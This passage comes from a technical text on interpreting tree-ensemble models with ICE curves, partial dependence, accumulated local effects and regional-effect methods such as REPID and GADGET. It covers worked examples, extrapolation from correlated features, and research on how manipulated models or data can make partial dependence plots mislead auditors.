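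Goldstein and colleagues found a similar pattern in a clinical trial in which 156 people with depression received either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine. They used BART, a Bayesian method that adds up many trees, to predict each patient's score on a standard depression scale after 15 weeks. The average predicted scores for the two treatments were about the same, but the predicted difference for individual patients ranged from about −3 to +3 points, a spread of almost 20% of the range of scores in the data. Married patients generally had better predicted results with cognitive therapy, and unmarried patients with paroxetine. If this pattern holds outside the model, a clinic that relied on the average would overlook a difference that matters to many patients.

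### The diabetes classifier

An average that isn't flat can also mislead, as it does in the forest that Goldstein and colleagues trained to predict diabetes from seven features, such as blood pressure and glucose concentration. Of the 332 people in the data, 109 had diabetes. The forest misclassified 22% of the people when only trees grown without a person's record voted on that person (the out-of-bag error rate). Predicting "no diabetes" for everyone would have misclassified 33%.

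Skin thickness, measured as a fold at the back of the upper arm, is a rough guide to body fat. The average curve, in log-odds, rises as the fold thickens, as a doctor would expect. But even among people with similarly thick folds, some curves are flat and others steep, so an average effect is too large for some people and too small for others. The slopes differ most at folds slightly thicker than 30 mm.

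Goldstein and colleagues coloured the curves by age and found that the steepest rises belonged mainly to younger people. They describe these rises as extrapolations because few young people in the data have thick skin folds. The forest therefore has the least evidence for the people whose curves differ most from the average. The log-odds scale may also cause some of the spread.

### Measuring the spread

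With a number for the spread, an analyst can compare features and check whether a subgroup is more uniform than the whole dataset. The simplest measure is the standard deviation of the derivative ICE curves, which shows where an interaction lies but depends on the smoothing window. However, its units are prediction per unit of the feature, so its values for age and income are not comparable.

The spread of the centred curves is in the units of the prediction. If cᵢ(v) is the centred curve of instance i and c̄(v) is the mean of these curves, the standard deviation at v is

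SD(v) = √[ (1/n) · Σᵢ (cᵢ(v) − c̄(v))² ]

When the forest's curves are centred at x = 1, their standard deviation is 0 at x = 4 and 0.3 at x = 7. When they are centred at x = 7, it is 0.3 at both x = 1 and x = 4. The standard deviation therefore depends on the reference value, as the plot does.

*REPID* (Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio, 2022) removes this dependence by subtracting each curve's mean instead of its value at one point. The table shows the centered curves for the two-tree forest at the four observed values of x. Both curves happen to have a mean of 0.5.

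| | x = 2 | x = 4 | x = 6 | x = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z = 0, minus its mean | −0.3 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| z = 1, minus its mean | 0 | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Average of the two | −0.15 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Distance of each curve from the average | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Summing the squared distances between the centred curves and their average, over all instances and grid values, gives 16 · 0.15² = 0.36 here. This total depends only on interactions. Effects that depend only on the other features shift a whole curve up or down, so centring removes them. Effects that depend only on x have the same shape in every curve, so subtracting the average curve removes them. However, the distances no longer show where the interaction occurs, because they are 0.15 everywhere although the curves diverge only at x = 5.

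The total also grows with the number of instances and grid points, so it is hard to interpret on its own. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) uses an index that averages the squared distances and takes the square root. For x in the two-tree forest, the index is 0.15, so an individual curve typically differs from the average curve by 15 percentage points. That would be large for a feature whose average curve moves by 0.2 but small for one whose average curve moves by 0.8, so it helps to report the average curve's movement alongside the index.

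An older measure, Friedman and Popescu's H-statistic, gives the share of the variance in predictions that the separate average curves can't reproduce. In the forest, the four predictions differ from their mean of 0.5 by −0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and −0.1, and the squares of these differences sum to 0.18. The average curves for x and z account for −0.15, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05, which leaves a remainder of 0.15 or −0.15 for each instance. The squared remainders sum to 0.09, so the squared H-statistic is 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5.

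The H-statistic's denominator includes the features' own effects, so the statistic can change when the interaction does not. In the REPID paper, Herbinger and colleagues simulated two equally strong interactions with the same feature. When they cut the main effect of one partner from 1 to 0.1, that partner's interaction had the higher H-statistic, while their own measure still ranked the two equally.

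### Importance scores that miss a feature

Cancellation also affects scores that rank features by how much their average curve moves. A common version is the standard deviation of the partial dependence curve over the feature's values. Palar, Saves and colleagues (2025), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations*, propose taking the standard deviation of each ICE curve first and averaging the results. For the two-tree forest, over the observed values of each feature, the two scores are:

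| Feature | Standard deviation of the average curve | Average standard deviation of the ICE curves |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| z | 0 | 0.17 |

z looks useless on the first score but almost level with x on the second, and the second better describes a feature that moves every prediction by 0.3. For the true function in the simulation by Goldstein and colleagues, X₂ gets 0 on the first score and 2.9 on the second, while X₁ gets 0.12 on both.

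Palar and colleagues prove that the average-curve score is a lower bound for their score if the function is additive or multiplicative in the features. The bound in fact holds for any function, because the standard deviation of an average of curves cannot exceed the average of their standard deviations. The two scores are equal when all the curves have the same shape, so a gap between them is a sign of interaction.

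They also report how much the individual scores vary between curves, to measure the interaction's influence. This measure can completely fail to detect an interaction. For example, two straight lines with slopes of −5 and +5 have the same standard deviation, and so the same score. Palar and colleagues add a correlation measure to distinguish interactions that only rescale a curve from those that change its shape.

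Their test cases, an analytical function and models of a wind turbine and an airfoil, all used smooth polynomial models and independent inputs. A forest is likely to cause more trouble because its ICE curves contain many small steps that reflect random variation in the sample. Each step adds to a curve's standard deviation, whereas averaging the curves cancels some of the steps. A feature with no real influence can therefore get a noticeably positive score, so an analyst should compare the scores with that of a column of random numbers added before training.

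### Averaging within subgroups

An average summarizes effects well if the instances it covers have similar effects. Scholbeck and colleagues therefore recommend replacing the single average marginal effect with several conditional ones. They compute the forward marginal effect for every instance, then fit a regression tree that predicts it from the instance's features. Each leaf is a subgroup with a readable definition, and the mean effect in the leaf is its conditional average marginal effect.

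Scholbeck and colleagues apply this to a model of house prices in Boston census tracts. One additional room raises the predicted median price by 5.43 thousand dollars on average, with a standard deviation of 68% of the mean. In one of the tree's four leaves, the average is 6.79 thousand dollars and the standard deviation is 31% of the mean. That leaf contains 113 tracts with at most 6.43 rooms on average and at most 11.38% of residents whom the dataset classes as "lower status". Their confidence interval formula uses the standard deviation and the subgroup size, and gives about 6.4 to 7.2 thousand dollars here. The interval is probably too narrow, because the tree's splits are chosen to make the standard deviation small. It also leaves out the uncertainty from training, because it treats the model as fixed.

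For a staircase function, these subgroups reflect where instances start on the staircase as well as interactions. With a step of 1, the forward effects of the four instances in the two-tree forest are +0.2 and 0 for z = 0, and −0.3 and 0 for z = 1. Splitting on z gives conditional averages of +0.1 and −0.15. The effects still differ within each group, even though its ICE curves are identical, because the instances start from different points on the same curve. A least-squares regression tree would split on x first, between 2 and 4, because that leaves slightly less variation than splitting on z. To find only which features interact with x, it is better to compare whole ICE curves.

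### Regional effects

REPID (regional effect plots with implicit interaction detection) compares whole curves. For one feature of interest, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Compute the ICE curves and subtract each curve's mean.
2. For every other feature and every possible threshold, divide the instances into two groups. In each group, add up the squared distances between the curves and the group's own average curve.
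3. Keep the split with the smallest total.
4. Repeat the search within each group until a group is too small, the tree is too deep, or the improvement is less than a chosen fraction of the previous one.

The average curve in each final group is a regional effect. In the two-tree forest, splitting on z groups identical curves together, so the total falls from 0.36 to 0 and each group's average curve equals the ICE curve of every member.

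Herbinger and colleagues tested REPID on a random forest of 500 trees, fitted to 500 simulated instances of

Y = 0.2 · x₁ − 8 · x₂ + 8 · x₂ · 1(x₁ > 0) + 16 · x₂ · 1(x₃ = 0) + ε

The slope for x₂ is 16, 8, 0 or −8, depending on x₁ and x₃. These four cases are about equally common, so the average slope is 4, which no instance has. The algorithm split first on x₃ and then, in both groups, on x₁. The first split removed 83.5% of the spread and the other two removed 14%. Under the true formula, the shares would be about 80% and 20%, so the forest (or the splitting) slightly underestimated the weaker interaction.

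They also fitted a forest of 500 trees to data on 891 Titanic passengers to predict who survived. On average, the predicted chance of survival falls with age until about 20 and then levels off, but the regional curves differ widely. For men in the middle and lower classes, the prediction drops sharply between infancy and age 20 or 30. For women who travelled in the upper or middle class or paid a high fare, it stays high at every age and rises slightly until 30. Sex accounted for 28% of the spread, class for 17%, fare for 13% and port of embarkation for 6%. The other 36% remained within the final groups, so even the regional curves only approximately describe individual passengers.

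### One set of groups for several features

REPID builds a separate tree for each feature of interest, so a model with ten features can produce ten different sets of groups. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) introduces GADGET, which adds up the spread for several features and looks for one set of groups that reduces the total. GADGET can also work with other types of effect, such as accumulated local effects or SHAP values.

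GADGET may split on the feature of interest itself, in which case the solution is not always unique. In the two-tree forest, splitting on x at 5 works as well as splitting on z. Where x is below 5, crossing x = 3 adds 0.2 for every instance and z = 1 adds 0.3. Where x is 5 or more, x has no effect and z = 1 subtracts 0.3. An analyst could correctly report either that the effect of x depends on z or that the effect of z depends on x.

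The most consequential example in the GADGET paper uses 3,373 defendants from the data that the news organisation ProPublica collected on COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores the risk of reoffending. Herbinger and colleagues trained a support vector machine to predict whether a defendant's score was high. On average, the predicted risk was slightly higher for African-American than for white defendants, and slightly higher for women than for men. GADGET split the defendants by age and then by number of earlier offences, which removed 86% of the spread. The differences by ethnicity and sex were larger in two of the four groups: people over 32 with more earlier offences and people under 32 with fewer. An audit that looked only at the average gap would have missed where the model treats people most unequally. (The model imitates the scores, so it does not show how COMPAS itself works.)

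When there are many features, they need to be filtered before GADGET is run. Herbinger and colleagues trained a forest of 500 trees to detect spam from 57 features of 4,601 emails, with an error rate of 4.8%. They first dropped the features whose ICE curves had almost the same shape, which left 30. A permutation test for interactions reduced these to 12. GADGET then found five groups, which removed 67% of the spread for the 12 features. The analyst reads 12 sets of regional curves instead of 57 ICE plots.

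An interaction may also be more useful for explaining one of its features than the other. In a forest that predicts hourly bicycle rentals, a single split on whether the day is a working day removed 88% of the spread for the hour and the working-day indicator. When the algorithm could also use temperature, it split working days by temperature, which reduced the remaining spread for the hour by a further 15% but the spread for temperature by only 3%. An analyst who dropped temperature because its ICE curves looked parallel would have missed how it changes the effect of the hour.

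### Clustering the curves

Another approach groups the curves by shape, then looks for features that distinguish the groups. In *VINE* (2019), Britton clusters ICE curves with similar slopes, fits a one-split tree to each cluster to find a rule that separates it from the rest, and merges clusters with similar rules. Britton evaluated the plots by measuring how well an automated method could predict from them. The cluster curves did better than partial dependence on all three datasets and better than the ICE curves on two. The second result is surprising because the ICE plot contains more detail. Britton suggests that averaging similar curves removes instabilities, some of which may come from extrapolation.

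The REPID paper criticises clustering the curves first and then finding a rule for each cluster. The analyst has to choose the number of clusters in advance, and the rules can overlap because each cluster gets its own. In the simulation with slopes of 16, 8, 0 and −8, two clusters separated the curves sensibly by x₃, but five clusters, which the algorithm merged into three, still mixed rising and falling curves. REPID avoids overlapping rules by considering only groups that a threshold can define, so it can miss a group of similar curves that no short rule describes.

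### How far to trust the groups

Regional methods identify the interacting feature, which an ICE plot can't do by itself. They also help when there are too many curves to read. For a dataset of 20,640 Californian neighbourhoods, Herbinger and colleagues considered the ICE curves uninformative and relied on regional curves. Plotting only a random sample of the ICE curves makes them easier to read, but may leave out a small subgroup with unusual effects.

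However, the groups come from decision trees and may share their instability. Herbinger and colleagues checked this for REPID with 30 simulated datasets, refitting each model on each one. For a random forest, the first split was on the same feature in all 30 runs, with nearly the same threshold. At the next level, one of the two branches split on one feature in 70% of the runs and on another in the other 30%.

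The GADGET paper reports a similar test in which the true function has five regions. The median number of groups was five for both a boosted model and a random forest, but the number ranged from two to seven for the boosted model and two to eleven for the forest. Some of this variation comes from the models, which learn slightly different interactions from each sample. It is reasonable to report the first split, but the later ones call for more caution. Refitting the model on resampled data and repeating the search shows which splits recur.

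Strong correlation between features makes even the first split unreliable. In one GADGET simulation, two features interacted and had a correlation of 0.9. Using the ICE curves of a neural network, the algorithm split on the wrong feature in 30% of the runs. The REPID paper proved that correlation with the feature of interest does not affect the splitting criterion, but the proof takes the fitted model as given. It does not rule out errors that arise because a flexible model can behave erratically where it has few data.

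The choice of model matters too. For REPID, Herbinger and colleagues fitted a support vector machine to the same 332 diabetes records that Goldstein and colleagues used for their forest. The support vector machine's average curve for skin thickness was almost flat, while the forest's rose. REPID first split the records at a glucose concentration of 133. Above that value, predicted risk rose with thickness and then fell. For women with lower glucose and at most five pregnancies, it dipped until about 20 mm and then rose. The groups removed only 49% of the spread. The forest's plot was in log-odds and the support vector machine's was in probability, which may explain part of the disagreement, but a researcher would have reached different conclusions about skin thickness depending on which model they saw.

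### Building the groups into the model

Regional curves can also serve as the model itself instead of describing one that is already trained. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* trains a boosted ensemble, uses the index of heterogeneity to find groups for each feature separately, and then fits a new model with one curve per feature and group. For bicycle rentals, the hour has one curve for working days and another for days off, while humidity keeps a single curve because it doesn't interact with other features. A single tree shared by all features would split humidity by working day too. On this dataset, the new model closed 83% of the gap in prediction error between a model with one curve per feature and a model that adds surfaces for pairs of features. In a study, 25 participants answered questions more accurately from its plots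 than from heatmaps of those surfaces.

In *Beyond Additive Decompositions*, Liu and Hiabu (2026) object to adding up feature effects at all. If we split a prediction function into main effects and interactions, the partial dependence of a feature contains only its main effect and a constant. SHAP values also include interactions, dividing each one equally between the features involved, but a feature's main effect and its share of an interaction can cancel. In the two-tree forest, the SHAP value of x for the instance (8, 1) is 0.05 − 0.075 = −0.025, which is close to zero even though changing x from 8 to 4 would raise the prediction by 0.3.

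Liu and Hiabu's alternative, Tensor Separation Learning, fits a sum of products, some with a minus sign. Each product contains one function per feature. The partial dependence of a single product on a feature is that feature's function multiplied by a constant, so averaging preserves its shape. The constant could be zero if the other functions took both signs, but the method allows only positive functions, which rules this out.

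The interaction in the simulation by Goldstein and colleagues shows how this works. Let s be 1 if X₃ is at least zero and −1 otherwise. The interaction is then 5 · X₂ · s, which we can rewrite with positive factors:

5 · X₂ · s = 2.5 · (2 + X₂)(2 + s) + 2.5 · (2 − X₂)(2 − s) − 20

The partial dependence of X₂ rises from 5 to 15 in the first product and falls from 15 to 5 in the second. The two curves sum to a flat line, as in the original plot. Plotting them separately shows both slopes, and the factors containing s indicate which instances each slope mostly applies to.

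Liu and Hiabu report that the method competes with black-box models on regression benchmarks. It doesn't explain an existing forest, so the analyst has to replace the forest with the new model. It produces one curve for each feature in each product, which can soon exceed the number of regional curves that REPID or GADGET would draw. It also predicts numerical outcomes, so using it for classification would require a version that handles probabilities.

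## Correlated features and predictions without data

When features are correlated, some of the artificial instances used to draw an ICE curve could not exist. A tree ensemble still returns predictions for them, and those predictions enter the plot and the average.

### Impossible instances

*Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2024) uses records of about 100,000 French car insurance policies, in which a driver's age and years since getting a licence have a correlation of 0.92. One driver is 85 and has held a licence for 62 years. An ICE curve for age changes this driver's age to 20 but keeps the 62 years. *Please Stop Permuting Features An Explanation and Alternatives* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives a more extreme example, in which a model uses both sex and pregnancy, and changing only one of them can produce records of pregnant men.

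The ensemble's output does not show when an artificial instance lies far from the data, because the leaves of each tree cover every possible combination of feature values. In each tree, the instance gets the value of the leaf it falls into, and that value comes from real instances that may be very different from it.

Suppose that in a small dataset every driver under 30 has held a licence for less than ten years, and everyone else has held one for longer. Tree A predicts a claim probability of 0.30 for drivers with less than ten years' experience and 0.10 for the rest. Tree B predicts 0.30 for drivers under 30 and 0.10 for the rest. A forest averages the two predictions.

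| Driver | Tree A | Tree B | Forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 20, licensed for 2 years | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Age 60, licensed for 40 years | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Age 20, licensed for 40 years (impossible) | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The 60-year-old's ICE curve for age drops from 0.20 to 0.10 at age 30. If both trees had split on experience, the curve would be flat, and if both had split on age, it would drop by 0.20. All three forests make the same prediction for every real driver, so accuracy tests cannot distinguish them. The size of the age effect depends on which of the two interchangeable features the trees happened to split on.

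Extrapolation can occur even with a single feature. Scholbeck and colleagues trained a random forest on one feature x, drawn evenly between −5 and 5, with y equal to x² plus noise. They computed the forward marginal effect of a step of 1 for each instance. Above x = 4, the step ends outside the training range, where the forest has no thresholds and its prediction is constant. The resulting effects are irregular, and Scholbeck and colleagues advise against interpreting them.

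Increasing x from 4.5 to 5.5 raises x² by 10. If a forest matched this curve up to x = 5 and predicted 25 beyond it, its prediction would rise by only 4.75, and a step of 1 from x = 5 would not change it. Only a tenth of the instances lie above 4, but the forest's errors on them would reduce the average marginal effect from 1 to 0.47.

### A curve through an empty quadrant

Goldstein and colleagues built a simulation with a region that contains no data at all. The outcome is

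Y = 10 · X₁² + 1(X₂ ≥ 0) + ε

where the noise ε has a standard deviation of 0.1. Both features lie between −1 and 1, and each instance falls with equal probability into one of three quadrants. The fourth quadrant, where both features are positive, is empty. Goldstein and colleagues drew 1,000 instances, fitted a random forest and plotted the ICE curves for X₁. The curves of instances with X₂ ≥ 0 had no marks to the right of zero, because no such instance had a positive X₁. They nevertheless rose there, roughly in proportion to X₁².

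The order of the splits explains the rise. Some trees split on X₁ before separating positive from negative X₂, and they send the artificial instances to leaves that contain only instances with negative X₂, whose outcomes do increase with X₁. Trees that first split on X₂ at zero have no instances with positive X₁ on the positive side of X₂, so they return the same prediction there for every positive X₁. The forest averages the predictions of both kinds of tree.

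In this simulation the rising curve has the right shape because the formula is additive. But adding a term to the formula that applied only in the empty quadrant would have left the data, the forest and the plot unchanged. Goldstein and colleagues conclude that whether such behaviour is desirable depends on the application, and add that a different algorithm would probably extrapolate differently.

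### Forests with correlated features

In real data, two features often rise together and leave two corners of the plot nearly empty. An empty quadrant with a sharp border is rare. Hooker and Mentch simulated two correlated features, x₁ and x₂, with 200 instances. Both were uniform between 0 and 1, with a correlation parameter of 0.9. The outcome was x₁ plus a little noise, so x₂ had no influence. They fitted a random forest and repeated the whole procedure 100 times.

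Near the data, the average forest's predictions were close to the true values. In the corners without data, they depended on both features. A tree's leaf can cover the corner where x₁ is low and x₂ is high in two ways. If the last relevant splits were on x₁, the leaf extends upwards from the instances where both features are low, and the prediction is low. If they were on x₂, the leaf extends sideways from the instances where both are high, and the prediction is high. The forest returns a value between the two, although the correct value is low.

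This distorts the ICE curves of both features. Take an instance with both features at 0.9. Moving x₁ to 0.1 should lower the prediction to 0.1, but the forest lowers it by less. Moving x₂ to 0.1 should change nothing, but the forest's prediction falls. Hooker and Mentch found that the ICE curves matched the true relationship reasonably well where there were data but could be very different elsewhere. As a result, x₂ seemed to matter more than it did. They describe the problem as bias for forests and mainly as instability for neural networks, whose predictions in the corners varied a lot between training runs.

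Their larger simulation has ten features, 2,000 instances and the outcome

y = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + 0 · x₆ + 0.5 · x₇ + 0.8 · x₈ + 1.2 · x₉ + 1.5 · x₁₀ + ε

Hooker and Mentch ranked the features by permutation importance, the increase in a model's error when the analyst shuffles one feature's values. Shuffling creates the same kind of artificial instance as an ICE plot. When all the features were independent, the forest ranked them in the order of their coefficients. When x₁ and x₂ had a correlation of 0.9 and the other features remained independent, the forest ranked x₁ and x₂ above x₃, x₄ and x₅, which have the same coefficient, and often above x₉, which has a larger one. Linear models ranked the features correctly in both cases. Every ICE curve of a linear model is a straight line whose slope is the feature's coefficient, however strongly the features are correlated, so the errors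 require both correlation and a flexible model.

The forest's partial dependence curve for x₁ changed less. Forests tend to flatten a relationship at the ends of a feature's range, and the correlation reduced this flattening, so the curve was closer to the truth. However, x₁ looked stronger than x₃ when their plots were side by side. Hooker and Mentch suggest that the trees split more often on the correlated pair because the two features together carry a strong signal.

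They also varied the sample size from 100 to 5,000. In larger samples, the exaggerated importance disappeared when the correlation was weak but only shrank when it was strong. These simulations had a numerical outcome and very little noise, so the numbers do not transfer to classifiers, but the mechanism does because classification trees make predictions in corners without data in the same way.

### Finding the unsupported parts

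The simplest way to spot predictions made without data is to mark each curve at its observed feature value. Goldstein and colleagues did this for a neural network that predicts the quality of 5,000 Portuguese white wines. For wines with little alcohol, the predicted score fell as pH rose and then began to increase, but there were no marks where it increased. They concluded that the model had probably carried over the upward trend from the more alcoholic wines.

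Marks show where a group of similar instances ends, but not how far an individual curve can be trusted. Hooker and Mentch therefore drew each ICE curve as a solid line only over the range of x₁ that is plausible given the instance's other features. They could calculate this range because they had chosen the distribution for their simulation. With real data, an analyst has to estimate it, which is difficult when there are many features.

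Hooker and Mentch warn that averaging only the solid parts can be strongly misleading. In the insurance example, the solid parts at age 20 belong to inexperienced drivers and those at age 60 to experienced ones, so their average falls from 0.30 to 0.10 even if both trees split only on experience.

Scholbeck and colleagues list several tests for whether a single point lies outside the data:

- **Convex hull.** The test asks whether the point lies inside the smallest convex shape that contains all the training instances. It is too lenient when the data have gaps. In the simulation by Goldstein and colleagues, the hull covers half of the empty quadrant.
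- **Proximity in the forest.** The analyst counts how often the point lands in the same leaf as each training instance. In the insurance example, two real 60-year-olds share a leaf in both trees, while the 20-year-old with 40 years' experience shares one with the older drivers in Tree A and with the younger ones in Tree B, and never has a match in both.
- **Outlier detection.** Local outlier scores compare a point with its nearest neighbours, and isolation forests measure how easily random splits separate it from the rest. Neither depends on the model under study.
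- **Comparison with a uniform distribution.** A test that Hooker proposed in 2004 asks whether a point is more likely to come from the data or from an even spread over the whole feature space.

The last test uses the ratio

R(x) = U(x) / (U(x) + P(x))

where U is the density of the uniform distribution and P is the density of the data. Values above 0.5 indicate extrapolation. In the empty quadrant P is zero, so R is 1. In the other three quadrants U is 1/4 and P is 1/3, which gives 0.43. The density P is unknown in practice, so the analyst adds random uniform points to the data and trains a classifier to tell the two apart. With many features, these random points leave most of the space unoccupied and the classifier performs poorly. Hooker's remedy was a classification tree that uses the expected number of uniform points in each region instead of a random sample.

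For marginal effects, Scholbeck and colleagues recommend dropping an instance that already lies outside the data, and shortening the step if only its end point lies outside. Both remedies change what the average describes. In their one-feature example, dropping the instances above 4 would give an average effect of about 0, which is correct for the remaining instances but not for the whole population. Shortening the step for some instances mixes effects of different step sizes, so the average no longer describes the effect of any single step size.

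### Accumulated local effects

A more systematic solution is to move each instance only a short distance. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, introduced accumulated local effects (ALE) for this purpose. The steps are:

1. Divide the feature's range into K intervals with edges e₀, e₁, …, e_K. Apley used quantiles, so that each interval contains about the same number of instances.
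2. For each instance, predict once with the feature at the upper edge of its interval and once with it at the lower edge, leaving the other features alone. Subtract the second prediction from the first.
3. Average these differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from left to right.
5. Subtract a constant c so that the curve has a mean of zero over the data.

The result is

ALE(v) = Σₖ (1/nₖ) · Σᵢ [f(eₖ, zᵢ) − f(eₖ₋₁, zᵢ)] − c

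The outer sum runs over the intervals up to the one that contains v. The inner sum runs over the nₖ instances in interval k.

A 60-year-old driver's age might be changed to 58 and 62, but never to 20. Some artificial instances are still slightly unrealistic but close to real ones, such as a driver whose age changes from 29 to 31 while their experience stays at nine years. Taking differences also removes the influence of the other features. Apley's example is f = x₁ + x₂², with x₁ and x₂ strongly correlated. Averaging predictions for instances near each value of x₁ would mix in x₂², which rises with x₁. Subtracting the prediction at the lower edge eₖ₋₁ from the prediction at the upper edge eₖ cancels x₂² and leaves only eₖ − eₖ₋₁.

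Apley tested ALE on a regression tree with 100 leaves, fitted to 200 noise-free instances generated from this formula. The partial dependence of x₁ was much too high around x₁ = 0.2, because it averaged over the corner with low x₁ and high x₂, where the tree had no training data and overestimated the outcome. The ALE curves were close to the true line for x₁ and the true parabola for x₂.

ALE also suits tree ensembles, whose predictions change in steps. Neighbouring intervals share an edge, so every threshold between the first and last edge falls within some interval and contributes to the curve, whereas a numerical derivative misses nearly all of them. ALE needs only two predictions per instance, regardless of the number of intervals. Apley applied it to the log-odds of a boosted classifier with 6,000 trees, using census records of 30,162 people. With that many records, one ALE curve takes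 about 60,000 predictions, while a partial dependence curve with 50 grid values takes 1.5 million.

ALE does not solve the problem of interchangeable features. For the insurance forest, it shows the same fall of 0.10 at age 30 as partial dependence, because the forest's prediction is the sum of a part that depends on age and a part that depends on experience, and both methods recover such a sum correctly. It is still impossible to tell from the data whether any of the effect should be attributed to age.

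### What accumulated local effects lose

The choice of intervals can change an ALE curve. In the two-tree forest from the earlier sections, the instances (x, z) are (2, 0), (4, 1), (6, 0) and (8, 1). The table shows ALE curves for x before centring, with two and four intervals.

| Edge | 1 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two intervals | 0 | | 0.2 | | 0.2 |
| Four intervals | 0 | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

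With two intervals, x raises the prediction overall, but with four it lowers it. The first of the two wide intervals contains (2, 0), whose prediction rises by 0.5 between the interval's edges, and (4, 1), whose prediction falls by 0.1. With four intervals, (4, 1) is alone in the interval that contains the threshold at 5, so the curve shows only the fall. The same trade-off applies to real datasets, though they have many more instances per interval. Narrow intervals contain few instances and give noisy averages, while wide ones move instances further from where they were observed. A single interval over the whole range gives the change in partial dependence between its ends. *BRP-GABLE* (2026), a rule-based prediction method, uses 20 quantile intervals for each continuous feature in its analysis of real data.

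ALE is still an average, so opposite effects cancel as they do in partial dependence. It can also have a shape that no individual curve has. Apley considers f = x₁ · x₂, where both features follow a standard normal distribution with correlation ρ. Every ICE curve for x₁ is a straight line with slope x₂, and partial dependence is zero everywhere. The ALE curve is ρ(x₁² − 1)/2. If ρ is positive, this curve is U-shaped because instances with a high x₁ tend to have a high x₂ and therefore a rising line, while those with a low x₁ tend to have a falling one, and ALE joins these local slopes into one curve. Apley calls the choice between the two summaries largely academic here, because the effect of one feature should not be read alone when it interacts strongly with another.

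*RHALE* (Gkolemis, Dalamagas and colleagues, 2023) addresses both weaknesses. For each interval, it reports the average and standard deviation of the local effects and plots their distribution. It also chooses intervals of different widths automatically, looking for the division with the smallest total spread, weighted by width, and slightly favouring intervals with many instances. By default, each interval must contain at least a twentieth of the data.

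Interval width also affects the estimated spread. Gkolemis and colleagues prove that the variance measured in an interval is the true variance between instances plus the variation of the average effect across the interval. A wide interval on a curved function therefore inflates the estimate of heterogeneity. In a simulation with 500 instances and a function whose slope was 2, −2, 5, −10 and 0.5 over successive ranges, automatically chosen intervals estimated the average and the spread better than any number of equal-width intervals.

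They also used Goldstein and colleagues' formula, in which the slope of X₂ is −5 or +5 depending on the sign of X₃. With 100 instances and 20 equal intervals, the estimates were far from the true average of 0 and spread of 5. The automatic method chose a single interval and recovered both.

X₃ determines whether the outcome rises or falls with X₂, but the method gives it an effect of zero and a spread of zero, which Gkolemis and colleagues take as confirmation that X₃ is unrelated to the output. The method does not detect the role of X₃ because it measures local effects as derivatives, which do not capture jumps. As published, it would therefore give every feature of a tree ensemble an effect of zero. Gkolemis and colleagues tested it on formulas and a neural network. Reporting the spread still works for trees if the analyst uses the differences in prediction between interval edges instead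 of derivatives. In the wide first interval of the two-tree forest, these differences are 0.5 and −0.1, with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.3, which is a clear sign that the average hides differing effects.

### Are predictions off the data a flaw?

Hooker and Mentch argue that explanations should avoid predictions far from the data because they are a source of error. They recommend alternatives such as retraining the model without a feature, or approximating the model with an additive one whose curves an analyst can read directly. Gkolemis and colleagues call ALE the only reliable choice when features are highly correlated.

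Liu and colleagues separate conclusions about the population from conclusions about the model. Conclusions about the population need extra assumptions, such as independent features or a model of known form, because the data cannot determine the true function where there are no observations. Conclusions about the model need no such assumptions, and the model's behaviour outside the training data can be of interest in itself. Xin and colleagues report that Grömping, in a 2020 study of effect plots, also considered partial dependence conceptually sounder than ALE.

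A simulation in the RHALE paper illustrates the disagreement. The function depends on s = x₁ + x₂. It equals s when s ≤ 0.5, 1 − s when 0.5 < s ≤ 1, and 0 when s > 1. In the data, x₂ is almost equal to x₁. The ICE curve for x₁ peaks at 0.4 if x₂ = 0.1, and at 0.1 if x₂ = 0.4. Gkolemis and colleagues count this difference as an error, because all real instances with the same x₁ have the same slope, so the true heterogeneity is zero. But the function contains an interaction between x₁ and x₂, and the ICE curves show it accurately.

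Whether a prediction without data matters depends on which inputs the model will receive. An insurer's training data may contain no 60-year-old beginners, but one may apply for a policy tomorrow. The ICE curve for experience gives the exact prediction this person would get, while an ALE curve could leave it out. In the clinical trial that Goldstein and colleagues analysed, switching a patient's treatment also produces an unobserved instance, and a doctor would want to know the prediction for it. Nobody will apply for a policy at age 20 with 62 years' experience, so the model's output there affects no one and only adds noise to the average.

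Even when a model's predictions away from the data matter, they describe only that fitted model. The three insurance forests make the same predictions for every real driver but different ones for the impossible driver, and retraining one could produce another. The weighted tree traversal that some software uses for partial dependence does not solve this problem either, because how it treats unlikely instances depends on the order of the splits.

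### Plots that mislead by design

Xin and colleagues show that someone can hide what a model does by changing its predictions mainly for combinations of features that hardly occur. The average curve then looks neutral, while nearly all real people get the same predictions as before. In their tests on the insurance records and on the COMPAS data about reoffending, the partial dependence of age became almost flat although the model still used age. Baniecki, Kretowicz and Biecek (2021), in *Fooling Partial Dependence via Data Poisoning*, instead alter the data over which the analyst averages. An auditor who holds the original data could notice the altered data, but not a change to the model itself.

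According to Xin and colleagues, guidelines from the US National Association of Insurance Commissioners ask insurers that set prices with tree-based models to submit plots of the relationship between each feature and the outcome. The guidelines also suggest that regulators look at the correlations between features. Checking correlations may not be enough, since Xin and colleagues produced misleading plots in a simulation with six features and a correlation of only 0.3 between each pair. Their altered model matched about 92% of the original model's predictions, but its plots showed no effect for a feature that mattered and a strong effect for one that did not.

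ICE plots can reveal the manipulation. When Xin and colleagues drew all the individual curves for age in the COMPAS data, the altered model's curves looked clearly abnormal. The 10th and 90th percentile curves looked much less abnormal, and a more careful manipulation might be harder to see even in the full plot. An auditor should therefore ask for every curve, with the observed values marked, rather than an average with a band around it. ALE should be harder to manipulate this way because it uses predictions close to real instances, where the altered model has to agree with the original. Xin and colleagues advise against using partial dependence plots to show that a model does not discriminate.

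## From the fitted model to the world

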